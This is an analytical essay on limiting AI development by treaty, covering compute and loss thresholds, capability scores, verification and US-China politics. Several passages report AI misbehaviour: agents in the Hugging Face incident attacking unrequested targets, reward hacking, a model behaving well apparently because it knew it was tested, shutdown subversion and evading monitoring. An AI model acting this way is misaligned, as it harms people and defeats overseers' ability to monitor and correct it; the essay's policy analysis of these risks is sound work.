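These figures are rough. Davidson (2026), in *Do scale-dependent algorithms cut against a software intelligence explosion?*, points out that many new techniques help large training runs much more than small ones. Estimates drawn from the largest models may therefore exaggerate how quickly the same ability becomes available at 10^24 operations or below. Progress is also uneven. Scher and colleagues cite an estimate that the transformer design behind today's language models cut the compute needed by a factor of about seven. A single invention like this could remove two years of safety margin from a treaty whose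 limits assumed steady progress.

Training compute already seems to be an unreliable guide to a model's capability. GPT-5 took less training compute than its weaker predecessor, GPT-4.5, according to Epoch AI. A compute ceiling set just below GPT-4.5's level would have stopped the weaker model and allowed the stronger one. Transformer's *Where have the really big AI models gone?* attributes the drop partly to a temporary chip shortage. If so, compute might become a better guide again as developers build larger data centres.

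In December 2026, Sam McCandlish, a co-founder of Anthropic, said that most of the Claude models the company had released that year took fewer than 10^26 operations to train, including some that had advanced the frontier. The Chinese technology site IT之家 reported this in *Anthropic 称今年多数 Claude 模型训练算力低于 10²⁶ FLOPs*. McCandlish attributed much of the recent progress to better algorithms.

The news alarmed some supporters of compute limits. backslashN (2026), in *backslashN's Shortform*, a post on the forum LessWrong, called it "really bad news" for international agreements that rely on monitoring compute, since dangerous training might soon fit on unmonitored hardware. Another commenter, Vladimir Nesov, replied that it depends on how much compute the dangerous abilities need. Nesov noted that "most" models could still leave out Anthropic's strongest ones, and guessed that the best of them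 needed more than 10^26 operations. This reading is fair, but the same progress will bring those models under 10^26 too.

### Lowering the threshold

The obvious remedy is to lower the compute threshold. Laws in California and New York use 10^26 operations to decide which developers must follow extra safety rules, and since June 2026 Anthropic has recommended 10^25 for large developers. McCandlish argued that the Hugging Face incident fell outside regulation only because the threshold was 10^26. He also expected the change to affect Anthropic more than most of its competitors, because the company believes it trains models more efficiently than they do.

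If efficiency grows sixfold a year, it cancels out a tenfold cut in about fifteen months. That is tolerable for a law that requires paperwork from developers, because covering a few more companies each year places little burden on society. It is less tolerable for a ceiling that prohibits training.

If the parties to the draft agreement divided their ceiling by six every year to hold ability constant, it would fall from 10^24 operations to less than 3 × 10^22 in two years. The limit on unmonitored chips would have to fall with it, from 16 H100s to fewer than three after one year and less than half of one after two. By then the agreement would be regulating powerful home computers. Scher and colleagues foresee this, but they doubt that anyone could monitor consumer machines and think it would be wrong to try.

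A lower ceiling would also restrict more civilian work. The first ceiling stops a handful of companies from building the largest models. A much lower one would also stop a hospital group from training a model on its own scans, or at least require it to get permission from an international body. Exceptions for narrow models would help, but someone would have to check that each model was narrow.

This explains why the draft even restricts research, which Scher and colleagues call controversial and normally a bad idea. If algorithms stopped improving, the ceiling would never need to fall. Without limits on research, negotiators would have to keep lowering the ceiling or let it become ineffective.

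### Measuring how well a model predicts text

On 22 November 2026 Jakub Pachocki, OpenAI's chief scientist, proposed a yardstick that avoids this kind of ageing. In OpenAI's *Perplexity and Intelligence*, Pachocki suggests that developers compare models by *pretraining loss*. During pre-training, a language model learns to predict the next *token*, which is a word or part of a word. Its loss is its average error on text that was not in the training data:

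loss = −(1/N) × Σ ln p

N is the number of tokens in the text, and p is the probability the model gave to each token that actually came next. A lower loss is better. A loss of 0.90 means the model is about as uncertain as if it were choosing between 2.5 equally likely tokens, and a loss of 0.76 reduces that to about 2.1. OpenAI also calls this measure log-perplexity.

A limit on loss does not become outdated as a limit on compute does, because loss reflects improvements in algorithms. If researchers find a way to train the same model with a sixth of the compute, its loss stays the same, so it stays on the same side of the limit. Developers can also measure loss before reinforcement learning begins, which gives an early warning.

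Pachocki mainly argues that major new abilities have appeared as loss fell. GPT-3.5, with a loss of about 0.99 on OpenAI's test text, could hold a fluent conversation. GPT-4, at about 0.91, could usefully reason step by step. OpenAI's models began to produce groundbreaking mathematics at about 0.76. Pachocki expects further transformative abilities between 0.70 and 0.68 but doesn't know what they will be.

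He proposes that developers agree on limits, defined by loss and other measurements, and cross each one only after reaching a stated milestone in understanding and monitoring their models. One such milestone would be a successor to today's practice of reading a model's *chain of thought*, the reasoning it writes out before it answers. The proposal is for companies, but a treaty between states could use the same measurements. Unlike in the draft agreement, each limit would come with a condition for lifting it.

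Anthropic's chief science officer replied on 4 December in *Measuring model capabilities for pacing the frontier* (Kaplan, 2026). Kaplan published Anthropic's loss figures and praised loss as a research tool, but found three drawbacks in using it as a limit.

The most damaging problem is that loss does not reflect what a model learns from reinforcement learning. Kaplan compared loss with Anthropic's version of the Epoch Capabilities Index, which combines results from many tests into one score. *Anthropic罕见公开损失曲线，曝光3代超强内部模型* (2026), from the Chinese technology outlet 机器之心, gave these figures for four OpenAI models.

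| Model | Pretraining loss (lower is better) | Capability score (higher is better) |
|---|---|---|
| GPT-4o | 0.904 | 127 |
| o1 | 0.904 | 142.5 |
| GPT-4.5 | 0.876 | 137 |
| o3 | 0.902 | 149 |

If developers had agreed not to go below a loss of 0.89, GPT-4.5 would have broken the limit, while o3, which scored 12 points higher on capability, would have complied. Anthropic's models also became more capable without a lower loss. Three successive versions of Claude Sonnet all had a loss of 0.279, but their capability scores rose from 130 to 132.9 and then 140.5.

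This pattern lasted for years. Zvi Mowshowitz notes in *OpenAI Shares Perplexity As Measure of Intelligence* that GPT-4 and GPT-5.2 had almost the same loss, although GPT-5.2 came nearly three years later. Nearly all of OpenAI's progress in that period came from post-training and the shift to models that reason in steps, so a limit on loss would have missed it. Kaplan's example therefore shows that a limit on loss alone would fail, but no one had quite proposed one. Pachocki had already acknowledged this weakness and proposed using loss alongside other measurements.

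Kaplan's second objection is that developers could make their models' loss look worse than it is. They might change the final stage of pre-training, or train the model towards a slightly different goal, without weakening the finished product. Customers do not buy a model for its loss, so a poor figure would do the company almost no harm.

The third objection is that a limit on pre-training would push developers towards heavier reinforcement learning, which Kaplan considers more dangerous. Flawed rewards can teach a model to pursue a high score by any means available. In Anthropic's automated tests for bad behaviour, where lower scores are better, four recent models scored 3.19, 3.10, 2.79 and 2.67, with larger pre-trained models scoring better. The sample is small, and Kaplan acknowledged that the best-behaved model also showed the most awareness that it was being tested, which may be why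 it behaved well. However, OpenAI has found that models with lower loss can do more tasks without writing out their reasoning, which makes them harder to monitor.

Loss depends on the text used for the test, which would be a bigger problem between states than within one company. OpenAI's GPT-6.2 Astra has a loss of 0.761 and Anthropic's Fable 5.2 has a loss of 0.237, yet their capability scores are only three points apart, at 176.4 and 179.4. Rival governments would need to agree on a common test text, probably in more than one language, and keep it out of everyone's training data. Pachocki thinks developers can find ways to compare their models if they commit to openness, but military laboratories are unlikely to do so.

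### Capability scores

Kaplan would keep loss as an early warning and add measurements of finished models, including a general capability score and tests of whether a model can evade monitoring. A capability score reflects gains from every stage of training, and o3 would have scored higher than GPT-4.5. According to 机器之心, Kaplan argues that companies would also find the score harder to manipulate, since a developer would have to make its product worse or lie about the results.

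That argument depends on the developer having customers. A state laboratory that trains models for its own army has none, so it could submit a deliberately weakened version without losing sales. Even honest scores vary with how the model is set up for testing. For example, Anthropic tested its own models in their best internal configuration and OpenAI's in their public one.

A further problem, according to *General capability* (Lewis 2026), is that AI has no equivalent of degrees Celsius, where one more unit always means the same amount. Going from 140 to 150 on an index may be a bigger or smaller step than going from 170 to 180. A fixed ceiling is still possible, because it only requires that the index put models in roughly the right order. But a treaty that allowed each side, say, five points of progress a year would make no sense, because the same five points could represent different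 amounts of progress.

The larger drawback of a capability limit is that a developer learns the score only after training at least part of the model, which can be too late for a state that fears the model's existence. Parties could test at intervals during training and stop when the score came close to the limit. But this relies on ability rising smoothly, and Pachocki's account of unexpected abilities gives them little reason to expect that. A capability limit is safer for deciding whether a finished model may go into service.

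### AI's share of AI research

A limit could instead apply to *recursive self-improvement*, the process many researchers fear most, in which AI systems build better AI systems with little or no human involvement. Casar wants to halt "the capacity for AI to develop new AI instead of humans", according to Orlando Advocate's *Sanders, Casar Introduce Legislation to Create New Federal Agency*. Kaplan proposes tracking how much AI speeds up AI research and how involved humans remain.

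The share of research done by AI is closely tied to the danger but hard to define. A clause might limit AI to half of a laboratory's research, but it would also have to define how to measure that half. AI could write nearly all the code while people choose every experiment, or people could approve hundreds of experiments a day that they barely understand.

A clause could instead concern how much AI speeds up progress, but experts who have studied the same company disagree about the size of that effect. METR, an organisation that evaluates AI models, investigated Anthropic in 2026 with unusual access. Mowshowitz, in *AI R&D Is Accelerating Towards Potential RSI in 2027*, reports METR's finding that capabilities were advancing at about twice their earlier rate, with a plausible range of 1.3 to 3 times. METR attributed about 80% of the acceleration to AI. Tadepalli (2026), in *R&D compute explains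 much of Anthropic's acceleration*, puts AI's share below half, because Anthropic was also giving its researchers far more computing power for experiments.

Tadepalli uses a model by another researcher, Ryan Greenblatt, in which:

software progress ∝ labour^0.55 × research compute^0.45

Labour here includes work by people and by AI. If AI increases labour tenfold while research compute stays the same, progress speeds up about 3.5 times. If research compute also grows tenfold, progress speeds up ten times. Tadepalli concludes that the evidence favours limits on the compute that companies use for research.

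Such a limit would cover the many experiments behind a new model as well as the final training run, whereas the 10^24 ceiling counts only the final run. It is also easier to define than AI's share of the work. According to the formula, however, it would slow self-improvement without stopping it, because labour could keep growing. Inspectors would also have to distinguish research from ordinary commercial use of the same chips.

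### Defining superintelligence

The Ban Artificial Superintelligence Act tries to define the prohibited AI directly, but its sponsors' short descriptions of it differ. The one-page summary covers AI that can "match or exceed" human performance across "a broad range" of domains or tasks, or that someone could easily modify to do so. The press release that Orlando Advocate reproduced covers AI that "exceeds" human performance across "most domains".

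Today's leading models already match skilled people at many tasks, so a prosecutor could argue that the first wording covers products on sale now. The second wording probably does not cover them, although it leaves open whether the comparison is with an average person or the best expert in each field. The choice of wording would therefore determine whether a treaty requires dismantling existing systems or only limits future ones.

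Both versions add a second test, whether a system could disempower humanity. The draft agreement has a similar definition, an AI so superhuman that it "could plan and successfully execute the destruction of humanity". This describes the danger well, but no laboratory can safely run the test. In their draft, Scher and colleagues avoid this problem with a legal presumption that anyone who exceeds the compute limits without authorisation is trying to build superintelligence, so inspectors never have to prove what the system could do.

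A different solution is to ban *precursor* traits, abilities that would make a loss of control more likely. MeriTalk lists the ability to subvert shutdown commands among the dangerous capabilities that the bill covers, and the press release mentions the ability to develop biochemical weapons. Evaluators can test for such traits one at a time, without deciding whether a model is superintelligent. But a model that can find and repair software flaws can also find flaws to exploit, including flaws in the software meant to contain it. The list would also omit dangers that nobody had thought of yet.

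The word "superintelligence" could itself cause confusion. Common Dreams' *Sanders, Casar Unveil Bill to Ban AI Superintelligence* reports that in September 2026 President Donald Trump told officials to write "super intelligence" instead of "artificial intelligence" in government documents. American and Chinese negotiators could therefore discuss a ban on superintelligence while one side meant all AI.

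### Small military systems

All these yardsticks are designed to find danger in the most capable general models. *The LLM Mirage* (January 2026) argues that compute thresholds therefore miss small military systems. A program that recognises vehicles from the air needs no knowledge of law or chemistry, and its developers can train it on specialised data with modest hardware. The other yardsticks would miss it too, because it would do badly on a broad test of ability and, if it does not predict text, would have no comparable loss.

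The draft agreement's exception for self-driving cars allows developers to improve software that detects and tracks people, which engineers could adapt to aim a weapon. Lowering the compute ceiling enough to cover such programs would also bring a huge amount of harmless software under the treaty.

The alternative is to define a weaponised system by its makers' intent and its capabilities, regardless of how much compute went into it. This would cover a small targeting program and exclude a large medical model. Testers could measure capabilities directly, for instance by checking how reliably a drone's software finds a person in a crowd, but intent would be much harder to establish. Like any rule based on purpose, the definition would also miss a general model that becomes dangerous by accident.

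## Could limits on AI development be checked, and would rivals accept them?

However negotiators define a limit, each government will want a way to check whether the other is keeping it. Daley (2026), in *Proving the Negative*, examines a hypothetical agreement between the United States and China. Each country would have to declare in advance any training run above an agreed size on certain kinds of chip, and accept monitoring of the run.

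Both countries could still train models as large as they liked, as long as they didn't do it in secret. The agreement is therefore close to a confidence-building measure, except that it would be binding. A cap on model size would need at least as much checking, because nobody could enforce it without being able to detect training runs.

Daley thinks rivals might want this warning if both expected to keep developing AI and neither thought a small lead would last. Each would then avoid an emergency effort to catch up after a surprise. A leader that expected a permanent advantage would have no reason to join.

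National law would require AI companies, cloud providers and operators of large computing clusters to keep records that nobody could alter without leaving a trace. A jointly run technical secretariat would receive a narrow selection of these records, compare them with chip inventories, and ask to visit a site if something looked wrong. The parties would agree beforehand on what counted as a serious breach and on its consequences.

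### What outsiders can see

A large training run needs thousands of chips in buildings with heavy power supplies and cooling, which satellites can photograph. How visible it is depends on where the parties set the threshold. The number of chips that a run needs is:

chips = C ÷ (s × T)

C is the number of operations in the run, s is the number that one chip performs each second, and T is the length of the run in seconds. The table assumes H100 chips working at half their top speed for 100 days, and 1.4 kilowatts of power per chip, including its share of the power used by the server and cooling.

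| Size of run (operations) | Chips needed | Power needed |
|---|---|---|
| 10^26 | About 23,000 | 32 megawatts |
| 10^25 | About 2,300 | 3.2 megawatts |
| 10^24 | About 230 | 0.3 megawatts |

The largest of these runs uses about as much electricity as 25,000 American homes, so it would be hard to hide. The smallest would fit in one large room and use about as much electricity as a big supermarket. The ageing of compute thresholds is therefore a bigger problem than it first appears, because violations become harder to detect each time the parties lower a ceiling.

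Even a visible data centre reveals little about what its chips are doing. The New Indian Express' *Who gets to set AI's speed?* points out that a data centre where an AI is training its successor looks the same from outside as one answering questions about recipes. An agreement could require owners to hand over logs of how they used the chips, but owners can falsify logs. Daley suggests also having the chips themselves produce cryptographic evidence of how they were used. This evidence could in principle show that a training run stayed below the threshold without revealing the model, the data or the training method.

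Several gaps would remain. A cluster left out of the inventory would produce no logs, so intelligence agencies would have to find it. Companies could split a training run between several sites or countries to keep each part below the threshold, and the secretariat would have to work out that the parts belonged together. Even with perfect records, training compute would be a poor guide to what a model can do, because better algorithms and longer inference also improve performance.

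The secretariat would also have to work quickly. If it discovered a secret training run only after the developer had finished and copied the model, the other country could no longer prevent it. Daley therefore wants checks during training and a fast procedure for challenging suspicious activity.

### Three inspections or seven

Even good monitoring technology would leave some doubt, and governments would have to decide how much to accept. The United States and the Soviet Union faced this decision in early 1963, when they were negotiating a ban on all nuclear tests. Seismographs could not always distinguish an underground test from an earthquake, so the Americans wanted to inspect suspicious sites. Nikita Khrushchev offered three inspections a year, and the Americans asked for seven.

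Daley points out that neither number came from a technical expert. Suppose fifty tremors a year looked suspicious and one of them was a secret test. If inspectors chose sites at random, three inspections would have a 6% chance of finding the test, and seven would have a 14% chance. Real inspectors would do better by visiting the most suspicious sites first. But seismologists could not say whether a 6% or 14% chance was enough to deter cheating. The two sides also disagreed about inspection procedures and the wording of the treaty. The treaty they signed later that year did not cover underground tests.

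Daley also draws on Nancy Gallagher's history of nuclear verification, which describes a dispute over hiding tests in underground cavities. A bomb shakes the ground less if it explodes inside a large enough cavity, but nobody knew how easily a state could dig one and conceal the work. Opponents of a test ban made the assumptions most favourable to a state trying to cheat, while supporters stressed the difficulty of the deception and the consequences of being caught.

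Negotiators would have similar arguments about compute. They would have to decide how large a secret run the system must be able to detect, how reliably and how soon. Daley expects some objections to expose real defects and others to be "killer amendments masquerading as engineering requirements". It may be difficult to tell which is which, because an opponent who warns that better algorithms will soon make the threshold useless could be right even if they are trying to wreck the agreement.

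### How better monitoring can make agreement harder

Daley's central claim is that solving one verification problem can worsen another. Suppose China fears that American monitors will learn too much from its data centres, so it restricts what they may see. The United States is then less sure that China is complying. American opponents of the agreement use this uncertainty to demand stricter checks, which would reveal still more about China's data centres. China becomes more fearful and restricts access further.

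AI could speed up this cycle. A program that finds signs of a secret training run could also be used to infer other information from records that look harmless. A series of reports on chip use might reveal how often a laboratory runs experiments, and a pattern of breakdowns might show how reliable a country's computing is in an emergency. China would also have to consider what the Americans could learn from the same records in five years, with much better AI. China could therefore be less willing to accept a more capable monitoring system.

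Nobody has tested this argument about incentives on an AI agreement. Past agreements suggest that states can sometimes prevent the cycle by keeping inspections narrow. Under the 1987 missile treaty, American inspectors stood outside a Soviet missile factory and X-rayed any container large enough to hold a banned missile. Soviet inspectors watched the output of a factory in Utah, and neither side needed to see how the other built its missiles.

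Daley wants something similar for compute and calls it *filterability*. The monitoring system would separate the evidence of compliance from everything else, and the inspected country could check what information had left its territory. Researchers have measured and reduced leaks of this kind in six limited verification tasks. Those results do not show that a complete monitoring system would withstand a hostile state. An agreement also could not stop intelligence agencies from combining the system's records with other information.

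Daley also proposes testing possible ways to cheat before negotiators take up fixed positions. Experts from both sides would agree on which ones to test. They would publish their conclusions with a range of uncertainty but keep the methods secret. An international Group of Scientific Experts did comparable work for the Comprehensive Nuclear-Test-Ban Treaty, but it took two decades. AI experts would have to work much faster, since a compute threshold can become badly outdated in a year or two.

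### Checks within a state and checks between rivals

Proposals for monitoring AI often borrow from nuclear verification without saying which kind they mean. *Trust, but P(verify)* (Panda and McKeon, 2026) distinguishes two kinds. The International Atomic Energy Agency (IAEA) checks within a state that a civilian nuclear programme is civilian, and tries to discover in time whether anyone has diverted enough nuclear material to make a weapon. Arms control verification works between states and lets each party judge whether the others are keeping their promises. It can use intrusive inspections, as the 1987 missile treaty did, or distant sensors, as the test-ban treaty's monitoring network does.

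An "IAEA for AI" would suit an agreement that allowed civilian training but required checks for forbidden work in civilian data centres. However, the IAEA can weigh uranium to find out whether any is missing, while computation leaves no material to weigh. Inspectors can count the chips in a data centre, but without records they cannot tell from the count what the chips did last month.

The second kind of check has to satisfy a rival that may be looking for military secrets. A government can force its own companies to admit inspectors and can punish them if they lie, but it has no such power over another government's laboratories. Even if American inspectors satisfied Washington that Anthropic was obeying the rules, their findings would therefore do little to reassure Beijing.

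Panda and McKeon think political obstacles have hindered nuclear verification more than technical ones, and they expect the same for AI. They may be right, but most of the tools for checking AI are still experimental, whereas nuclear negotiators could start with working seismographs and satellites.

### How ready the tools are

In *AI Verification is needed for the US & China to pace AI development*, Amodo gives examples of what verification tools might prove. An operator might have to show that a data centre was only running models and not training them, that the model it ran had passed certain safety tests, or that a training run used the code and data the parties had agreed on. Amodo is a hardware engineering company that builds such tools, so it has an interest in being optimistic about them.

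Amodo is building a pilot system on a single rack of Nvidia H200 chips. Devices called taps, attached to the network cables, copy the data passing in and out. A verifier can then repeat a sample of the recorded work on a trusted machine and check whether the results match, a method called *recomputation*. If the operator claims the chips are running only an approved model, the outputs should be ones that model would produce. Amodo is also working on power analysis and on ways to wipe a machine's memory.

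The startup Lucid Computing has set up racks of H100 servers on which a government-funded team tries to defeat verification methods. The team controls the test plan and publishes failures as well as successes, so its results are better evidence than a company's own demonstration.

A rack holds at most a few dozen of these chips, while a run of 10^26 operations needs tens of thousands. Verifiers can check a sample of racks, so the main difficulty with scaling up may be knowing that they have tapped every cable and found every data centre. Amodo says that its tools would have to work alongside intelligence gathering, whistleblowers and audits.

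Some of the tools fit only one kind of rule, and Amodo says it needs governments and companies to decide which claims matter most. Engineers therefore cannot finish the verification system until politicians choose what to limit, but politicians will hesitate to choose a limit until they know it can be checked.

### Whether AI is the wrong kind of thing to limit

Some critics think arms control is based on a complete misunderstanding of AI. AI Frontiers' *Nuclear Non-Proliferation Is the Wrong Framework for AI Governance* (2025) argues that AI is too general for such controls, that states cannot withhold what others need to build it, and that its advantages are a matter of degree.

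The article contrasts nuclear power, which supplies less than a tenth of the world's energy, with AI, which has uses throughout the economy. AI might help someone build a weapon of mass destruction, but so might a doctorate in physics, and states do not regulate doctorates as weapons. This is a good argument against restricting AI as a whole, but a weaker one against limiting only the few largest training runs. Most users of AI would hardly notice such a limit at first, though it would become more burdensome as the parties lowered it.

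The second argument is that AI has no equivalent of plutonium or enriched uranium. Chips come closest, but smugglers have brought large numbers of advanced Nvidia chips into China despite American controls, Chinese companies may learn to make their own, and better algorithms reduce the number of chips a developer needs.

Supporters of monitoring reply that chips are physical objects that people can count. One Taiwanese company, TSMC, makes most of the advanced ones, using machines from one Dutch company, ASML. The smuggling shows how a control works when the receiving country never accepted it, so it is poor evidence of how an agreement would work if China had joined. In Daley's imagined agreement, Chinese law would require Chinese companies to declare their chips. But nobody knows exactly how many smuggled chips China already has, and a government that planned to cheat would use those first.

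AI Frontiers also argues that nuclear weapons are unusual because a state either has them or does not, and even an old, crude bomb changes its standing in the world. AI is more like aircraft carriers or electricity, in that better versions bring greater advantages. The article presents this difference as a reason to avoid the methods used to control nuclear weapons, but the difference also makes verification easier. If a slightly larger model brings only a slight advantage, inspectors can miss a few violations without disaster.

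The article concedes that superintelligence might give whoever builds it first a lasting advantage, but treats this as unproven. If it did, one undetected training run could decide the contest. The people who most fear superintelligence therefore need the strictest checks. Those who expect gradual progress could accept looser checks, but they have less reason to want a limit at all.

In *Artificial Intelligence Arms Control Would be a Disastrous Mistake*, written for the National Institute for Public Policy, an American think tank, Dodge and Hochberg (2026) make a harsher case against AI arms control. They call it a category error to treat AI as a weapon that inspectors can count and diplomats can limit. In their view, the United States and China are competing over industrial inputs such as chips, factories, skilled people and electricity. Inspectors taking an inventory would also see no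 change when a model switched from writing a legal brief to helping with a phishing campaign.

The example is correct, but it counts more against limits on use than against limits on training, which apply whatever the model does later. Dodge and Hochberg also want the United States to deny China chips, cloud computing and manufacturing equipment. Those controls can work only if someone can keep track of chips. An agreement would need more complete tracking, because it fails if it misses one sufficiently large cluster, while export controls help the United States even if they only slow China down. Dodge and Hochberg's own examples show gaps in the present controls. In 2025 Singapore charged three men over servers that allegedly contained restricted Nvidia chips, and Reuters found at least eleven Chinese organisations seeking access to such chips through cloud services.

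Their stronger objection is that China would sign an agreement and break it, while American courts would hold American companies to it. They compare this to Germany's violations of the Treaty of Versailles. But other governments knew about those violations and did nothing, so better inspections would not have saved that treaty. The parties to an agreement need a response to violations that they are willing to carry out. For a limit on training, the obvious response is to resume training, which a country with a technical lead could do quickly.

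Another reply is that an agreement can regulate how companies develop AI without capping anything. It could require them to follow certain steps and let auditors check that they did. *Verifying International Agreements on AI* (2025) gives the example of states checking that a powerful model goes into wide use only after someone has evaluated its risks to international security. A newer article from AI Frontiers, *An International AI Slowdown Is Ready Whenever Politicians Are*, proposes that the United States and China give auditors comprehensive access to their major AI companies instead of waiting for advanced verification technology.

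Auditors could learn things that can't be learned by counting chips, such as whether people still choose a laboratory's experiments. But Coe and Vaynman's theory predicts that rivals will refuse comprehensive access, because the auditors would see nearly everything that the companies and their military customers want to hide. Auditors would also miss any company they didn't know about.

### The campaign to slow down

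On 28 July 2026, more than 1,200 employees of leading AI companies published a letter asking the US government to support an international effort to develop the tools needed "to deliberately pace the frontier of automated AI development". Although they did not yet call for a slowdown, they wanted governments to have the option, because each company and country is under pressure not to slow down alone.

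About 10% of Anthropic's employees, 3% of OpenAI's and 2% of Google DeepMind's had signed the letter, according to a rough count reproduced in Mowshowitz's *Frontier Lab Employee Open Letter*. The signatories included OpenAI's chief scientist and Anthropic's chief executive, and both companies endorsed the letter. Nate Soares of the Machine Intelligence Research Institute, where Scher and colleagues drafted their agreement, complained that the letter played down the danger of human extinction.

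Anthropic's chief executive went further in September, arguing in *We Must Pace the Frontier* that companies should now slow the rate at which they make models more capable (Amodei, 2026). Amodei's first reason is that AI had been advancing much faster since about the summer, mainly because it was helping to build its successors. The second is the Hugging Face incident, in which a group of AI agents attacked targets that nobody had asked them to attack. Amodei worries that within six to twelve months a more capable group with similar faults could take over the internet through a network of hijacked computers.

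The essay proposes three steps. First, each leading company would give outside evaluators the same kind of access its employees have, and Anthropic promised to do this immediately. Second, companies in democratic countries would agree on safety standards and limits on the rate of progress. Third, democratic governments would try to reach agreements with authoritarian ones. In Panda and McKeon's terms, the evaluators are a check within a state. They would help the American government much more than the Chinese one, unless China trusted them too.

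The New Indian Express describes four levels of possible cooperation with China in Amodei's plan, rising from a ban on AI-assisted biological weapons to a full pause. The third is a "speed limit" on recursive self-improvement. Amodei cites the Cold War's Strategic Arms Limitation Talks (SALT) as a model for it. The newspaper objects that SALT limited missiles, which satellites could count, while nobody has built an instrument that measures how fast AI is improving itself. Kaplan's proposal to track AI's contribution to research might eventually provide such a measure inside a company, but a rival would have to believe the company's figures.

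Amodei's follow-up essay of 30 November, *We Must Pace the Frontier, Part 2* (2026), outlines American legislation. The proposals include a possible wait of 60 to 90 days before a company could use a powerful new model to develop a more advanced one, according to Common Dreams' *As Anthropic CEO Calls for AI Slowdown*. A waiting period is easier to check than a speed limit because an inspector mainly needs to know when the company finished the model and when it started using it for research. Amodei still calls a complete pause "infeasible and undesirable", partly because authoritarian states might then build advanced AI first.

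Other people doubt that AI companies should decide this. Karpf (2026), in *Who Should Pace the Frontier?*, agrees that a commercial race is dangerous but notes that Amodei's company is winning it and preparing to sell shares to the public. Fist, Khan and colleagues, in *23 low-regret recommendations for AI policy*, are unsure whether the benefits of pacing outweigh its drawbacks. They still want the United States to fund verification research and prepare for diplomacy, since neither will be available at short notice.

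### Washington and Beijing

Donald Trump rejected the idea within days of Amodei's September essay, calling fear of AI a "hoax" and saying, "Whoever wins AI, wins." Treasury Secretary Scott Bessent said that if China took the lead, "nothing else would matter." Wiblin's *A plan for how the new Congress saves us from AI disaster* describes Trump as still strongly against both pacing and binding regulation in December.

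The administration restricts AI when it sees a national interest in doing so. Fortune (2026) reported in July that the administration had spent two months restricting and selectively releasing advanced models with few clear rules, and that Anthropic had suspended two of its models for several weeks to comply with export controls. The administration is therefore willing to slow an American company, but it has not accepted an international limit that would oblige it to do so.

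The stock market also makes restraint difficult. Axios' *AI labs face prisoner's dilemma as momentum grows for safety slowdown* (2026) estimated that about 40% of the American stock market depended on expectations about AI. A president who agreed to a ceiling on training would risk a fall in share prices as well as a Chinese lead.

Wiblin reports that the Democrats' victory in the November elections will give them at least 250 seats in the House and 56 in the Senate, but overriding a presidential veto takes 290 and 67. A domestic law may attract some Republican votes, since four in five Americans want the government to keep AI safety rules even if this slows development. But Congress cannot negotiate a treaty on the president's behalf.

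China has called for international cooperation on AI, and in July 2025 it proposed a World AI Cooperation Organization. Dodge and Hochberg see this as an attempt to slow the United States while China catches up. But Alberto Romero, in *The AI Industry Has Finally Discovered the Hardest Test*, reports that Beijing dismissed Amodei's plan as a "Cold War playbook" and that the Global Times, a Chinese state newspaper, called it an attempt to hold back China's AI.

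This doesn't prove that China would refuse every limit. Amodei wants tighter chip controls and says that pacing need not sacrifice America's lead, so China was asked to welcome a plan designed to keep it behind. Offering the same limits for both countries would test China's intentions better, but the United States has not done so. The two governments have agreed only to hold a dialogue and set up a channel for incidents.

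The New Indian Express describes a mathematical model of such a race from KU Leuven, a Belgian university, and the Future of Life Institute, which campaigns on the dangers of AI. The model has four possible outcomes, depending on how far apart the rivals are, how much the winner gains, how bad it would be to lose control of AI, and how sure the rivals are that there is anything to win.

- Both countries pause because each sees this as the best choice.
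- Both race because each wants to win before the other does.
- Both would prefer to pause, but each fears that the other will cheat.
- The leader pauses, and the country behind races to overtake it.

Verification helps most in the third case, where it can remove the fear that prevents an agreement. It does little for countries that would rather race even if each knew exactly what the other was doing. Trump's and Bessent's remarks suggest that Washington would now rather race. The newspaper also reports that, in the model, the country behind stops racing when it fears a catastrophe more, not when it has fewer chips. If so, giving China evidence of dangerous incidents might do more to bring about an agreement than another round of export controls.

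### Countries outside the agreement

An agreement between the United States and China would not bind other countries, and Daley acknowledges that a real system would need the cooperation of those with large numbers of chips. If China stayed out, it would be the most immediate problem. Sebastian Raschka calculated in *How Far Behind Are Open-Weight Models?* (December 2026) that the best open-weight model, China's Kimi K3.1 Pro, was about three months behind the best closed models available to the public. The best American open-weight model was about six months behind.

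If the United States and its allies stopped improving their models for a year and China did not, the Americans would probably lose much of their lead within months. If Chinese developers continued at the same rate, their models would draw level after about three months and be nine months ahead by the end of the year. That estimate is probably too pessimistic, because American companies have stronger models that they have not released, and Chinese developers may depend on copying. Dodge and Hochberg think that DeepSeek, a Chinese company, almost certainly trained its model on the outputs of Western ones. Such developers would have less to copy if the leaders stopped.

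If China joined an agreement, few of the remaining countries could soon train a comparable model from scratch, because they would need chips from companies in countries that had probably joined. The draft agreement by Scher and colleagues would deny them those chips. But a country outside the agreement could keep retraining the open-weight models it already had without breaking any promise. Because open-weight models trail the best models by three months, the weights available everywhere when the agreement took effect would be nearly as capable as the best models it covered.

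Control over chips may not last either. Dodge and Hochberg cite estimates that Western control of the most important technologies will weaken substantially within five to ten years. Scher and colleagues think the halt they propose might have to last for decades, by which time many more countries could be making their own advanced chips.

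## What would a nuclear agreement have to define?

A nuclear agreement would avoid most of the problems with chips, AI companies and countries that don't join. Only nine countries have nuclear weapons, and they could all limit AI in their nuclear forces without slowing AI development elsewhere. They would still have to decide which parts of a nuclear system the limit covers, and what a person must do in each part.

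China and the United States define NC3 differently. Su, Wan and colleagues (2025) write in *Pragmatic Approaches to Governance at the Artificial Intelligence–Nuclear Nexus*, a report for the Stockholm International Peace Research Institute, that in China the term refers mainly to the software and applications of command systems. The American definition includes the infrastructure for following events, planning, making decisions, and directing and managing forces. If both countries signed a clause on "AI in NC3", China could plausibly exclude its radars, but the United States could not.

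The American definition is broad. The US Air Force alone owns more than 100 separate NC3 systems, according to Shanahan's *Artificial Intelligence and Nuclear Command and Control* (2025). Shanahan, a retired general, was the first director of the Pentagon's Joint Artificial Intelligence Center. These systems do very different jobs, for which people have proposed different rules.

### From the first warning to the missile

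Nuclear command begins with detecting an attack. Satellites and radars produce more data than people can monitor, and AI can pick out a missile launch from it. The Federation of American Scientists (FAS, 2025) reports that experts at its workshop believed AI was already part of some nuclear command systems, mainly in early warning and signals processing. A ban could mean giving up a benefit, since NTI's *Nuclear Security Implications of AI and Emerging Technologies*, which draws on expert interviews, lists greater confidence in warnings among the opportunities.

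In *Asserting Human Control to Reduce the Dangers of AI and Nuclear War*, Kimball (2026), who directs the Arms Control Association in Washington, proposes separation instead of a ban. Early-warning algorithms would stay physically disconnected from launch authority, so that a false alarm could not start a launch by itself.

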